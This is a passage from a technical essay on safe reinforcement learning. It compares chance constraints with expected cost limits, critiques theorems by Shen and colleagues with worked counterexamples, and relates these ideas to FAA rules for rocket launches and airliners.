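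*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different form of the same correction. The paper considers T + 1 steps, gives each safe step a credit of α/(T + 1) and each unsafe step a penalty of 1 minus that credit, and requires the expected total penalty, net of credits, to be at most zero. Without discounting, the credits add up to α and the rule is E[N] ≤ α. With discounting, the failure probability can exceed α by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ_c for a fixed T. To remove the excess, the paper reduces the credit per step until the discounted credits add up to αγ_cᵀ. This correction matters more for longer tasks. With α = 5% and γ_c = 0.995, by the reasoning above, the uncorrected rule guarantees a failure probability of at most 5.4% for T = 30, but for T = 1,000 its bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

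*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts instead with a condition that every sufficiently safe policy satisfies. If a policy stays safe with probability 1 − α, its expected discounted number of safe steps is at least (1 − α)/(1 − γ_c). With α = 5% and γ_c = 0.995, the bound is 190 out of a possible 200, which allows up to ten discounted violations. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for safety, so the paper tightens it with a slack term, which can preserve the required safety up to a chosen horizon.

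#### Shen and colleagues' theorem

Shen and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Theorem 5. They set the discounted limit to α, without the factor γ_cᵀ, and state that meeting this limit implies the window constraint if the discount factor is large enough and T is small enough. They advise using a discount factor close to 1, but do not show how to choose it for a given T.

The proof compares the expected discounted number of violations over all future steps with the expected undiscounted number in the next T steps. If the discounted number is at least as large, a limit of α on it also bounds the undiscounted number, and by Boole's inequality the probability of any violation in those T steps is at most α. Discounting reduces the contribution of the first T steps, but the discounted number also includes violations after step T. Raising the discount factor γ_c and shortening T make the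 reduction smaller and the later contribution larger, until the later contribution exceeds the reduction.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of being in an unsafe state is p at every future step. With γ_c = 0.995, the discounted total is 199p and the undiscounted total over T steps is Tp, so the argument works for windows of up to 199 steps.

The argument fails if no violation can occur after step T, because the later contribution is then zero and cannot offset the loss from discounting. The proof's claim that this contribution is positive for every policy and state is true only if later violations are possible.

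A delivery robot provides a counterexample. Suppose its only risk is a 5.02% chance of a collision at a road crossing on the last step of its run, and that it then stays parked in a safe place whether or not it collided. Its expected discounted cost just before the crossing is 0.995 × 5.02%, or slightly under 5%, and the cost from every earlier state is lower. The robot therefore meets a discounted limit of 0.05 from every state, but violates the 5% window constraint even with T = 1. The same happens for any discount factor γ_c below 1 if the collision probability is between α and α/γ_c, although this range shrinks as γ_c approaches 1.

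An excess of 0.02 percentage points hardly matters in practice, but the lack of a stated limit on T is a larger problem. If a robot has an independent 0.025% chance of a brief violation at every step, its expected discounted cost is just under 0.05 with γ_c = 0.995, but its chance of a violation in the next 1,000 steps is 22%. The theorem excludes this case by requiring T to be small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. Limiting the expected discounted cost to αγ_cᵀ avoids both problems, although it is stricter.

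#### Measured costs and collisions

Shen and colleagues also measured how cost relates to collisions in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. They trained policies with CPO and a related algorithm, PCPO, at cost limits between 40 and 180 and with a safety discount factor of 0.995. They recorded how often a collision occurred within 3, 10 or 30 consecutive steps. In the main text they call the relation between cumulative cost and collision probability linear, but in the appendix they report a clear positive correlation and warn that the curves may be unstable, partly because the test used only 25 trajectories.

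These measurements do not test the conversion, because the cost limit in Theorem 5 is a probability, and so below 1, whereas the lowest limit in the experiment was 40. Longer windows had higher collision probabilities at the same cost, which the paper also counts as support for the theorem. But this would happen under any policy, because a window of 30 steps includes the first 10. The correlation does suggest that, for these policies on this task, lower cost went with fewer collisions. By the exact relation above, the ratio between the two depends on how long collisions last, so it may differ for another robot or training method.

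### An exact conversion with a safety flag

Boole's inequality overstates the failure probability because it counts repeated violations in the same run. The designer can avoid this by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in a run and 0 to later ones. A failed run then has a total cost of 1 and every other run has a total cost of 0, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the failure probability. Controller A has an expected cost of 0.095 and controller B has one of 0.001, so a limit of 0.05 correctly rejects A and accepts B.

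To recognise the first violation, the cost function needs the safety flag as part of the state. It charges one unit if the present state is unsafe and the flag still reads "no", after which the flag changes to "yes" for the rest of the run. In symbols,

P(failure) = E[Σₜ 1(s₀, …, sₜ₋₁ are all safe) × 1(sₜ is unsafe)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At most one term of the sum can be 1. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this construction to turn a bound on the probability of ever entering a hazardous region into an ordinary expected cost limit.

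The charge can also be applied at the end of the run, when the flag shows whether the run has failed. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) do this in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* and find an optimal policy by solving two linear programmes in sequence. Their solution is exact when there are finitely many states and actions. For tasks in which the controller must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, they use a three-valued flag that shows whether the run is still under way, has succeeded or has failed.

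The flag doubles the number of states, and the policy must be able to observe it. As with any joint constraint, nothing discourages further violations after the first.

The conversion is exact only if the cost is undiscounted. With discounting, a first violation at step t adds γ_cᵗ to the cost instead of 1. The expected discounted cost then equals the failure probability of a run that continues after each step with probability γ_c. With γ_c = 0.995, such runs last 200 steps on average, so the discounted cost is a poor measure of safety for a task that takes 1,000 steps.

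If the software requires discounting, a designer could assign a cost of 1/γ_cᵗ to a first violation at step t, which cancels the discount exactly. The state must then include the time. At step 1,000 the cost would be about 150 units, and sample estimates would be noisy because a few runs would have costs this large while many would have none.

### Which formulations transform into which

Wachi and colleagues say that one formulation in their survey *can be transformed* into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind permits exactly the same policies. A conservative approximation only has to permit a subset of those policies. Even a constraint that no policy can meet would satisfy this condition, so a designer still has to ask how much reward an approximation gives up.

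A budget that the total cost must respect with probability 1 can be converted into a cap on the cost of each step, equal to the remaining budget. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the amount left. The cap depends on the costs so far in the run, so the remaining budget has to be part of the state, like the safety flag.

The survey applies the same idea to expected costs and concludes that an expected cumulative cost limit can be converted into a cap on the expected cost of each step, equal to the average budget remaining at that step. But this average depends on the policy, whereas the survey defines the caps as fixed numbers in the constraint.

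Fixed caps on the cost at each step cannot, in general, permit exactly the policies that meet a cumulative limit. In a task with two steps and an undiscounted cost limit of 1, one policy might incur a cost of 1 at the first step and nothing at the second, and another might do the reverse. Both meet the limit, so each cap must be at least 1 to permit them. Those caps also permit a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at each step, whose total of 2 breaks the limit. This example does not contradict the survey's result for joint chance constraints, because a conservative approximation needs only fixed caps that add up to α, as in risk allocation.

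In *FISAR*, Sun, Kim and How (2020) equate a strict requirement on every step of a finite run with a limit of zero on the undiscounted number of violations. The equivalence also holds if the limit applies to the average over runs, because that average is zero only if violations have probability zero. Sun, Kim and How argue that when the limit is above zero, nobody can assign the permitted violations to particular steps in advance. Their example is a video game in which the player can survive a certain number of attacks, whenever they come.

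## Which harms each requirement suits

A designer who can convert a failure bound into a cost limit still has to choose which of the two to aim for. The choice depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible and whether it gets worse the longer it lasts.

### The case for a chance constraint

Careful driving cannot make up for an irreversible harm such as a death, but under a limit on average cost, good performance elsewhere can offset it. Suppose an operator assigns a cost of 1 to a bump and 1,000 to a fatal collision, and limits the average cost to 2 per run. A robot that bumps into two people in every run complies, and so does one that never bumps into anyone but kills someone in one run out of 500. If a software update reduces the first robot's bumps to one per run, the operator can then introduce shortcuts that kill someone in one run out of 1,000 and still comply.

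A bound on the probability of a fatal collision rules out this trade, because reducing the number of bumps does not loosen the bound. This holds only if the bound covers fatal collisions alone. If bumps also count as violations, a run with a bump and a run with a death each count as one failure, so preventing the bump in one run allows a death in another. That is far worse than allowing one death for every 1,000 bumps prevented. A designer who wants to rule out such trades therefore needs a separate bound for each severity of harm.

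If each death is assigned a cost of 1 million instead of 1,000, the same limit on average cost allows at most one death in 500,000 runs. This works, but the operator then controls the death rate indirectly, through the assigned cost. A regulator who already has a maximum death rate in mind can state that rate directly.

### The case for an expected cost limit

Many harms vary in size and duration, but a joint chance constraint depends only on whether a violation occurred. Schmid and colleagues (2023) compare two hypothetical policies for a three-step task. One becomes unsafe at the first step in 10% of runs and stays unsafe, so it averages 0.3 unsafe steps per run. The other is unsafe only at the last step, in 20% of runs, and averages 0.2. If the two are otherwise equally good, a method that penalises every unsafe step will always rank the second policy higher, however large the penalty.

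Schmid and colleagues call the first policy safer because it has the lower failure probability. That is right if a violation is a crash. If each unsafe step is instead a minute of exposure to a toxic gas, and harm is proportional to exposure, the second policy causes less harm on average.

An expected cost limit also encourages control policies that limit the damage after a violation. A robot that has knocked someone over adds to its cost with every further step in an unsafe state, whereas under a joint chance constraint the run has already failed and further unsafe steps make no difference.

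### A warm room and a crash

As an example of a reversible harm, Schmid and colleagues (2026) describe a building that reaches 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C. The discomfort is of little concern, and the building can cool down again.

In an invented example with two offices, a run is one summer and any hour above 23 °C is a violation. Office A reaches 24 °C for a single hour every summer. Office B has no violations in 96% of summers but spends 500 hours at 30 °C in each of the other 4%. A joint constraint that allows at most 5% of summers to contain a violation rejects A and permits B. Measured in degree-hours (degrees above 23 °C multiplied by hours), A averages 1 per summer and B averages 140. A limit of 10 degree-hours on this average permits A and rejects B, which the occupants would surely prefer.

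The joint constraint also lets a controller designed to save electricity switch off the cooling for the rest of the summer after the first warm hour. Redefining a run as a single day would limit the shutdown to the rest of that day.

Counting violations is misleading for an air crash, because the aircraft stays crashed. If every step from the crash onwards counts as a violation, a crash in a 100-step flight has a cost of 100 at the first step and 1 at the last. A limit on expected cost would therefore treat a crash on take-off as a hundred times worse than one on landing. The designer can correct this by counting the crash only once, but the expected cost is then just the probability of failure.

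Schmid and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the joint constraint suits systems that return to their initial state after each run, repeat the task indefinitely, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken. A fleet of cheap, replaceable drones nearly meets these conditions if the only harm is the loss of a drone. The office does not meet them, because its occupants still want a cool room after the first warm hour. Even a crash meets them only partly, because the number of people it hurts can vary widely.

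### How an optimiser uses permitted risk

If a policy can reduce its costs by taking more risk, the optimal policy takes as much risk as the failure bound allows. Some of the resulting failures may therefore be deliberate rather than accidental. The 2023 paper finds that when every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy under a joint constraint may favour actions that are likely to cause a violation.

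In the paper's vehicle simulation, the optimal policy had an average cost of 7,260, and under it the vehicle continued through the forbidden area after a first violation. A method that penalises every unsafe step made the vehicle leave the area as quickly as it could, but its cost was about 4% higher (7,580) for the same 90% safety.

A second simulation, of a fishery, involved an irreversible harm. The controller had to catch as much fish as possible in 100 steps, with at least a 75% probability of keeping the stock above 13 units throughout. Below that level the stock almost never recovered, even if fishing stopped. Under the joint constraint, the controller fished harder early on, and when the stock was in serious danger it tried to catch whatever was left. It caught 130.13 units on average, compared with 121.69 for the method that penalises every step.

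That second method did not protect the stock either. It delayed crashing the stock until near the end, when few penalised steps remained. A fishery that wants fish in later years would have to include the value of the remaining stock in its objective, because neither method counts anything after step 100.

#### A controller that fails on purpose

The 2026 paper illustrates the problem with an example that has one decision. The controller can give up, which has a cost of 0 and always fails, or try, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. It must succeed with a probability of at least 25%.

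Let q be the probability that the controller tries. It succeeds with probability q/2, so q must be at least 0.5. Its expected cost is q, so the optimal policy sets q = 0.5. This policy deliberately makes no attempt in half of runs, and 75% of all runs fail. Trying every time would double the success rate to 50%, but it would also double the expected cost, and extra safety brings no benefit under the requirement.

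A stricter requirement reduces the number of deliberate failures but does not remove the incentive for them. If an attempt succeeds 99% of the time and the requirement is 95% success, the controller needs to try in only 96% of runs. It gives up in the other 4%, so about four out of five failures are deliberate.

Replacing the chance constraint with a limit on the expected number of violations would change nothing here, because a run has at most one violation and the expected number therefore equals the failure probability. The incentive comes from the objective being minimised, which is low for a failed run. If the objective also included a penalty of more than 2 units for each failure in the original example, trying every time would minimise it. The designer would then need to know how large a penalty a failure deserves, which a chance constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

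### Counting only the cost of safe runs

Schmid and colleagues propose an objective that ignores the cost of unsafe runs, because fuel savings, for example, do not matter to an airline if the flight crashes. They call the result *safe-optimal control*.

Leaving every unsafe run out of the average would create a new incentive to fail. Suppose a robot has drifted far off course and would need 40 units of energy to finish safely, when a typical run needs 16. If it crashes, the run isn't counted, and the average energy use is lower than if it had finished.

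The proposed method therefore allows expensive safe runs to drop out as well. It gives each run a weight a between 0 and 1, and solves

minimise E[a × cost of the run], subject to E[a × 1(the run is safe)] ≥ p

where p is the required probability of safety. Unsafe runs get a weight of 0, and so do safe runs whose cost is above a cut-off. The weighted safe runs must still make up a share p of all runs. Once a run is too expensive to count, failing brings no further saving, so the designer can have the controller keep it safe at no cost to the objective.

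Dynamic programming can solve this if the state includes the cost so far and the safety flag. After the last step, the algorithm also chooses whether to count the run. Storing the extra information takes a lot of memory. For a vehicle on a flat square, a grid of 50 by 50 positions and 225 cost levels has 562,500 states.

#### The delivery-robot experiments

Schmid and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering a forbidden area. It had to succeed with at least 60% probability while using as little driving effort as possible. Under the standard joint constraint, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery and otherwise took a long but safe route. The safe-optimal policy reduced the average driving effort of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7, or about 10%, over 1,000 runs.

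They then compared the two methods on four courses with different obstacles, again aiming for 60% success. The table shows the average cost per run.

| Course | All runs, standard | All runs, safe-optimal | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, safe-optimal | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, safe-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 12.53 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
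| Simple with a slit | 9.46 | 11.39 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 10.16 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 5.93 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Failed runs under the standard method had costs below 1 because most of those robots stayed near the start. These runs lower the overall average, so the standard method looks better in the first pair of columns. Safe-optimal control reduced the cost of successful runs by 1% to 24%.

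The methods also differ in what accepting more risk achieves. On the course with a slit, the robot could take a short, dangerous route through a narrow gap or a longer route around it. As the weight on safety increased, the safe-optimal policy's success rate rose from 46% to 96%, and the average cost of a successful run rose from 12.41 to 16.99. Accepting more risk therefore lowered the average cost of a successful run, whereas under the standard method it only increased the number of robots that stayed at the start.

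These results do not show that the new policy is safer for bystanders, because the experiments count a robot that never arrives as a failure, just like one that enters the forbidden area. Most failures under the standard method were robots that had barely moved, whereas the safe-optimal policy's failures came from risky manoeuvres along the edges of forbidden areas. About 40% of runs failed under each method, so the new policy may well have replaced missed deliveries with collisions. The operator might welcome that, but pedestrians would not, so the designer should set separate bounds for collisions and missed deliveries.

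#### What remains unsolved

Policies with different levels of safety can be equally good under the new objective. In the one-decision example, trying in half of all runs produces a 25% share of safe runs, each costing 1, for a weighted cost of 0.25. Trying every time produces a 50% share. If each of those safe runs has a weight of one half, the weighted cost is again 0.25. The new objective no longer favours giving up on purpose, but still allows it.

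To break such ties, Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation that fixes the cost at its minimum and maximises safety. But as written, it maximises the weighted share of safe runs, which is 25% for both policies, so it cannot choose between them. Maximising the unweighted probability of safety would select the policy that always tries. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity in systems with more than a few steps, so the problem may be rare in practice.

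The method also does not limit the harm after a first violation, since an unsafe run has a weight of 0 whatever happens next. All the evidence comes from simulations of a vehicle with a two-dimensional position. The computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a coarse grid can overstate safety. The paper bounds this error, which shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, so a designer can compensate with a stricter requirement. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but it took 91 to 132 minutes per course and found lower-cost successful runs than dynamic programming on only one of the four courses.

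### Rocket launches

The US launch rule in the eCFR combines both kinds of requirement. The expected number of casualties among the public, excluding people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring operations, must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch. The probability that any one person in this group becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁶ per launch. For workers at neighbouring operations, the limits are 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁵.

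The collective limit is an expected cumulative cost limit in which each casualty counts as 1. The individual limit is a joint chance constraint on harm to one person during the whole launch. Without the collective limit, a rocket could fly over a city of 5 million people and expose each of them to a risk of one in a million, causing an average of five casualties per launch. Without the individual limit, an operator could concentrate the entire permitted collective risk on one person living near the launch pad, who would face 100 times the permitted individual risk. When the collective risk is at its maximum, the individual limit requires it to be spread over at least 100 people.

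Neither limit takes account of whether the casualties happen together. The expected number of casualties is the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is the same whether people are hurt one at a time or all at once. Take two invented rockets, each launched near 1,000 people:

| | Rocket A | Rocket B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a break-up | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Casualties in a break-up | 1 person, in one break-up out of 1,000 | All 1,000 people |
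| Expected casualties per launch | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk to each person, if spread evenly | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected casualties given a break-up | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Both rockets meet the collective and individual limits. The last row is relevant to a third requirement, which covers high consequence events in areas the operator does not control. An operator can meet it by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure mode, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ *conditional expected casualties*. This is the average number of casualties given that the failure happens, so a low probability of failure does not reduce it. Rocket A just meets this threshold, while rocket B exceeds it by a factor of a million.

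Rocket B's operator would have to use another option in the rule, such as a system that can abort the flight or enough demonstrated reliability to satisfy the regulator. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) also gives guidance to operators proposing an alternative method with an equivalent level of safety.

The rule on flight aborts also requires an operator who relies on them to set limits that stop a rocket from adding to the risk in uncontrolled areas once it can no longer achieve a useful mission. A joint chance constraint on mission success would not provide this protection. The limits must also avoid aborts that would create more collective risk to the public than continuing the flight.

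### Airliners

The system safety rule for large aircraft, § 25.1309, sets a separate probability requirement for each severity of failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect in September 2024, defines the levels in words:

| Severity | Example of the effect | Required likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant reduction in safety margins | *Remote*: not expected on every aircraft of the type, but possible several times across a number of them |
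| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew | *Extremely remote*: possible a few times in the operational life of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft | *Extremely improbable*: not expected in the operational life of all aircraft of the type |

A manufacturer therefore cannot offset a higher risk of catastrophe by reducing the number of major failures, as it could under a single limit on average harm. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

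#### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers usually express these likelihoods as an average probability per flight hour, and an average can hide dangerous flights. Suppose a backup system is broken on 1% of flights without anyone knowing, and the main system fails once in 10 million flight hours. If the failures are independent and losing both systems is catastrophic, the average is one catastrophe per billion flight hours. But on flights where the backup is broken, the risk is one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the average.

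The FAA calls a failure *latent* if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. According to the agency, its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with one other failure. The 2024 amendment adds three conditions for catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight:

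- The manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once either latent failure has occurred, the remaining average probability of the catastrophe must still be remote.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The backup system in the example does not meet the last condition, because it is broken on 1 flight in 100. Inspecting it about ten times as often could bring it within the limit. The condition on the remaining probability works like a window chance constraint, since it limits the risk from the aircraft's present state instead of averaging it with the risk on healthier aircraft.

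The FAA first proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure, except where this was impractical. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that the limit would apply even if a catastrophe required three or four further failures. The final rule keeps the limit only for cases where a latent failure and one other failure would together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must eliminate other significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimise how long they can go unnoticed, unless the system would still meet the requirements for catastrophic and hazardous failures with the latent failure already present.

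#### How long a failure lasts

The same amendment takes duration into account for system failures that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Engineers multiply the expected loads by a safety factor to decide how strong the structure must be. For the moment of failure, this factor depends on the probability that the failure occurs. For the rest of the flight, it depends on

Q = T × P

where P is the probability of the failure per flight hour and T is the average number of hours the aircraft then spends in the failed condition. Q is approximately the expected share of flight time spent in that condition, so it is closer to an expected cumulative cost than to a failure probability. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, Q is 0.00001 if the condition lasts one hour on average and 0.0001 if it lasts ten.

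## Why a randomised policy can do better under the same limit

In the two-route example, the cautious route fails in 1% of runs and earns 10 on average, the fast route fails in 9% and earns 20, and the regulator allows 5%. A robot that always takes the same route has to take the cautious one, so it earns 10 on average. If it instead takes the fast route with probability q, its failure probability is 1% + q × 8% and its average reward is 10 + 10q. The largest q within the limit is 0.5. A robot that chooses its route by tossing a fair coin at the depot fails in 5% of runs and earns 15 on average.

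The always-cautious policy leaves four percentage points of permitted risk unused, and the coin lets the robot use them. Under a 3% limit, the robot could take the fast route a quarter of the time and earn 12.5. Under a limit of 9% or more, it can always take the fast route, so a coin no longer helps. Shen and colleagues cite Altman for the claim that the best policy under an expected cost limit is always random when states and actions are countable. This claim is too strong, because a fixed policy is optimal when the limit is loose enough.

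A penalty for failures does not produce the right mixture by itself. With a penalty of λ per failure, the cautious route is worth 10 − 0.01λ and the fast route 20 − 0.09λ, which are equal at λ = 125. With a smaller penalty, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. With a larger one, it always takes the cautious route. At 125, every mixture of the two has the same value, so the designer has to work out the probability of each route from the limit. A training method that keeps adjusting λ may keep switching between the two routes.

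### The geometry of mixing

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its failure probability on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. A weighted draw between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, because both quantities are averages over runs. Draws among more policies fill in the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all their points. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points contains every policy's point. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) note in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* that the expected discounted totals that all policies can achieve form the convex hull of those that deterministic policies achieve.

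The *deterministic frontier* is the highest reward that any deterministic policy can achieve under each possible limit. Mixing helps at a given limit only if the frontier there lies below a straight line between two other points on it. Mixing therefore never helps if the frontier is concave, meaning that each extra unit of allowed risk adds no more reward than the one before.

Suppose the robot gains a third route that fails in 5% of runs. If this route earns 17, it beats a fair coin between the original two routes under a 5% limit. Under a 3% limit, randomising still helps, because an even mixture of the cautious route and the new one earns 13.5. If the new route earns only 12, the fair coin between the original two remains the best choice under the 5% limit.

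#### How many policies a mixture needs

With one limit, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough to achieve the best result. The achievable results form a two-dimensional region whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the best result lies on an edge between two corners. Each further limit adds a dimension and may require one more policy in the mixture. Altman's book and the work of Feinberg and Shwartz cover this rule for constrained decision processes.

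For example, suppose at most 2% of runs may have a collision and at most 3% may be late. One route has neither problem but earns nothing. A second earns 10 and has collisions in 10% of runs, and a third earns 10 and is late in 10%. The best mixture uses the second route 20% of the time, the third 30% and the first 50%, for an average reward of 5. No mixture of only two routes that meets both limits earns more than 3.

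The same rule follows from the linear programme over state-action frequencies. With 1,000 states and one safety limit, the programme has 1,001 constraints, not counting the requirement that no frequency be negative. Some optimal solution therefore has at most 1,001 non-zero frequencies. Every state that the robot visits needs at least one, so at most one state can have two. The robot can therefore act deterministically in every state except one, where it chooses randomly between two actions. This assumes that reward and cost share a discount factor.

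#### Joint chance constraints

Schmid and colleagues (2023) extend the rule to joint chance constraints and to systems with continuous states and actions. Once the state includes the safety flag, the probability of a safe run is an expected value, so an optimal policy is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies that choose actions based on the state, the time and the flag.

Their algorithm searches for the penalty at which the optimal policy changes from too risky to safe enough. At each step, it finds the best deterministic policy for a penalty halfway between the current bounds, checks whether this policy is safe enough, and discards half of the range. It ends with one policy on each side of the requirement and uses the safer one with probability

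p = (required safety − safety of the riskier policy) / (safety of the safer policy − safety of the riskier policy)

For the two routes, this gives (0.95 − 0.91) / (0.99 − 0.91) = 0.5, which is the fair coin. Before the first step, the excess cost of the resulting mixture is at most a quarter of the initial penalty range, and each step halves this bound. In a vehicle simulation that required 60% safety, the algorithm reached its tolerance of one millionth after 20 steps.

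The search approaches the optimum but may not reach it. The linear-programming version from 2024, also by Schmid and colleagues, first calculates the critical penalty itself. It then finds the lowest-cost and the safest of the deterministic policies that are optimal at that penalty, and mixes the two.

### Flipping-based policies

Shen and colleagues claim that under a window chance constraint, which must hold from every safe state, some flipping-based policy is always optimal.

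Their Theorem 1 reduces the problem to a separate choice at each state. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total reward if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows an optimal policy, and let P\*(s, a) be the probability that the next T states are then all safe. According to the theorem, the best action probabilities in state s maximise the average of Q\* while keeping the average of P\* at or above 1 − α.

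Theorem 2 applies the geometry of mixing to this choice. Each action is a point with coordinates P\* and Q\*, so two actions are enough, and the controller only has to solve

maximise w Q\*(s, a₁) + (1 − w) Q\*(s, a₂)

subject to w P\*(s, a₁) + (1 − w) P\*(s, a₂) ≥ 1 − α

The candidate actions a₁ and a₂ and the weight w can differ from state to state. By Theorem 3, a deterministic policy is enough when α = 0. Theorem 4 extends the claim about flipping-based policies to a limit on the expected discounted number of violations.

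#### A gap in the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from the assumption that some choice of action probabilities at state s meets the constraint there and earns more than the optimal policy. A new policy then uses these probabilities at s and follows the optimal policy everywhere else. This new policy is claimed to be feasible, which would contradict the optimality of the original.

But changing the policy at s also affects the risk from every state that can lead to s within the window, so the new policy may violate the constraint at states where the old one met it. Ayton and Williams describe this coupling between states. Their planning algorithm, Vulcan, handles it by imposing a separate constraint on each state history, strict enough to guarantee the overall bound. The resulting policies fall a few percent short of the optimum on average.

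#### A counterexample with three actions

The following counterexample is new, not taken from the literature, and a brief search turned up no published correction of the theorem. Let α = 10% and T = 2. A robot passes through a gate, where it has a 5% chance of a violation at the next step and otherwise arrives at a junction. At the junction it has three options:

| Action | Reward | Chance of a violation at the next step | Chance of a violation within two steps |
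|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Dash | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Alley | 0.4 | 0% | 10% |

The alley is a safe state, but the next step leads to a violation with probability 10%, which just meets the limit. All other moves lead to a place where the robot stays safe permanently. No other step earns a reward, and the policy may depend only on the current state.

Let d be the probability of dashing and e the probability of taking the alley. From the junction, the chance of a violation within two steps is 0.2d + 0.1e, which must be at most 0.1. From the gate, two steps cover the gate itself and the first step after the junction, so the robot must also satisfy

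0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2d ≤ 0.1

This limits d to 5/19, or about 26%. Dashing gives more reward per unit of risk than the alley, so the best policy dashes with this probability. It uses the rest of the junction's risk allowance on the alley, which it takes with probability e = 9/19, or about 47%, and it waits the remaining 26% of the time. Its expected reward from the junction is 5/19 + 0.4 × 9/19, or about 0.453.

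No policy that uses only two of the actions earns more than 0.4. A policy that only waits and dashes earns at most 0.263 because of the limit at the gate. If the robot never dashes, its best option is to take the alley every time, which earns 0.4. If it never waits, any dashing breaks the limit at the junction, so it again earns at most 0.4. A flipping-based policy therefore loses about 12% of the achievable reward.

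Theorem 1 covers only the constraint at the junction, so under it the robot should dash half the time, for a reward of 0.5. Under that policy, the chance of a violation within two steps of the gate would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%, well above the permitted 10%.

The example satisfies the paper's technical assumptions, which allow discrete states and actions but require the next state to be a continuous function of a noise variable with a probability density. Drawing the noise from separate intervals, one for each outcome, meets this requirement.

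#### What survives

Two actions were too few because the junction affects the constraints through two numbers, its risk over one step and its risk over two. In general, a state affects the constraints through its risks over the next 1, 2, …, T steps, and T + 1 actions per state are enough. This is because, at each state of an optimal policy, one can replace the action probabilities with others that use at most T + 1 actions and, if later behaviour stays the same, keep the same T average risks and earn at least as much on average. Making this replacement at every state leaves the one-step risks unchanged, therefore also the two-step risks, and so on up to T steps. The new policy therefore meets every constraint and earns no less. For T = 1, two actions are enough, so the claim about flipping-based policies is right in that case. For T = 2, the bound is three, which is the number the counterexample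 needs.

The conclusion of Theorem 3 also holds. With α = 0, no action may carry any risk of a violation at the next step, whatever happens elsewhere. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with some actions removed, for which a deterministic policy is enough.

Theorem 4 reuses the faulty argument, but its conclusion can be proved in a similar way to the T + 1 rule. An expected discounted cost has no fixed window, so a state affects the cost from earlier states only through a single number, the expected discounted cost from that state onward. Two actions can keep this number unchanged without reducing the reward.

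The difficulty with windows also disappears if the limit applies only to the starting state, or to the average over starting states. For example, a robot that starts at the junction and has to satisfy the limit only there can dash half the time and earn the predicted 0.5. In both cases the requirement limits a single number, and a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal if those policies can use the time and the safety flag.

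### Training a mixture

Shen and colleagues' practical method uses the average over starting states, so it does not depend on Theorem 1. They consider policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, and draw the parameters from a probability distribution. Theorem 6 states that choosing at random between two sets of parameters can do as well as any other distribution. It also states that randomising is strictly better if the deterministic frontier is strictly convex over some range of limits, so that each extra unit of risk brings more reward than the one before. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-route example, the frontier is a staircase, flat between 1% and 9%, and tossing a coin still helps.

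The training algorithm draws random risk limits between 0 and 1 and uses an existing method to train one policy for each. A linear programme then finds the mixture weights that maximise the average reward while keeping the average risk within the required limit. At most two policies need a weight above zero. If the trained policies were the three routes above, with the third earning 12, the programme would give the third a weight of zero and the other two equal weights. The mixture's reward approaches the best possible as the number of limits grows, provided that each trained policy is optimal for its own limit (Theorem 7).

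The designer must train several policies instead of one, without knowing in advance whether the frontier has a convex stretch that makes the effort worthwhile. The weights are also the same in every state, unlike those in Theorem 2, a limitation the paper notes. When the controller runs, it repeats the draw at every step, whereas the theorems concern a draw between whole policies.

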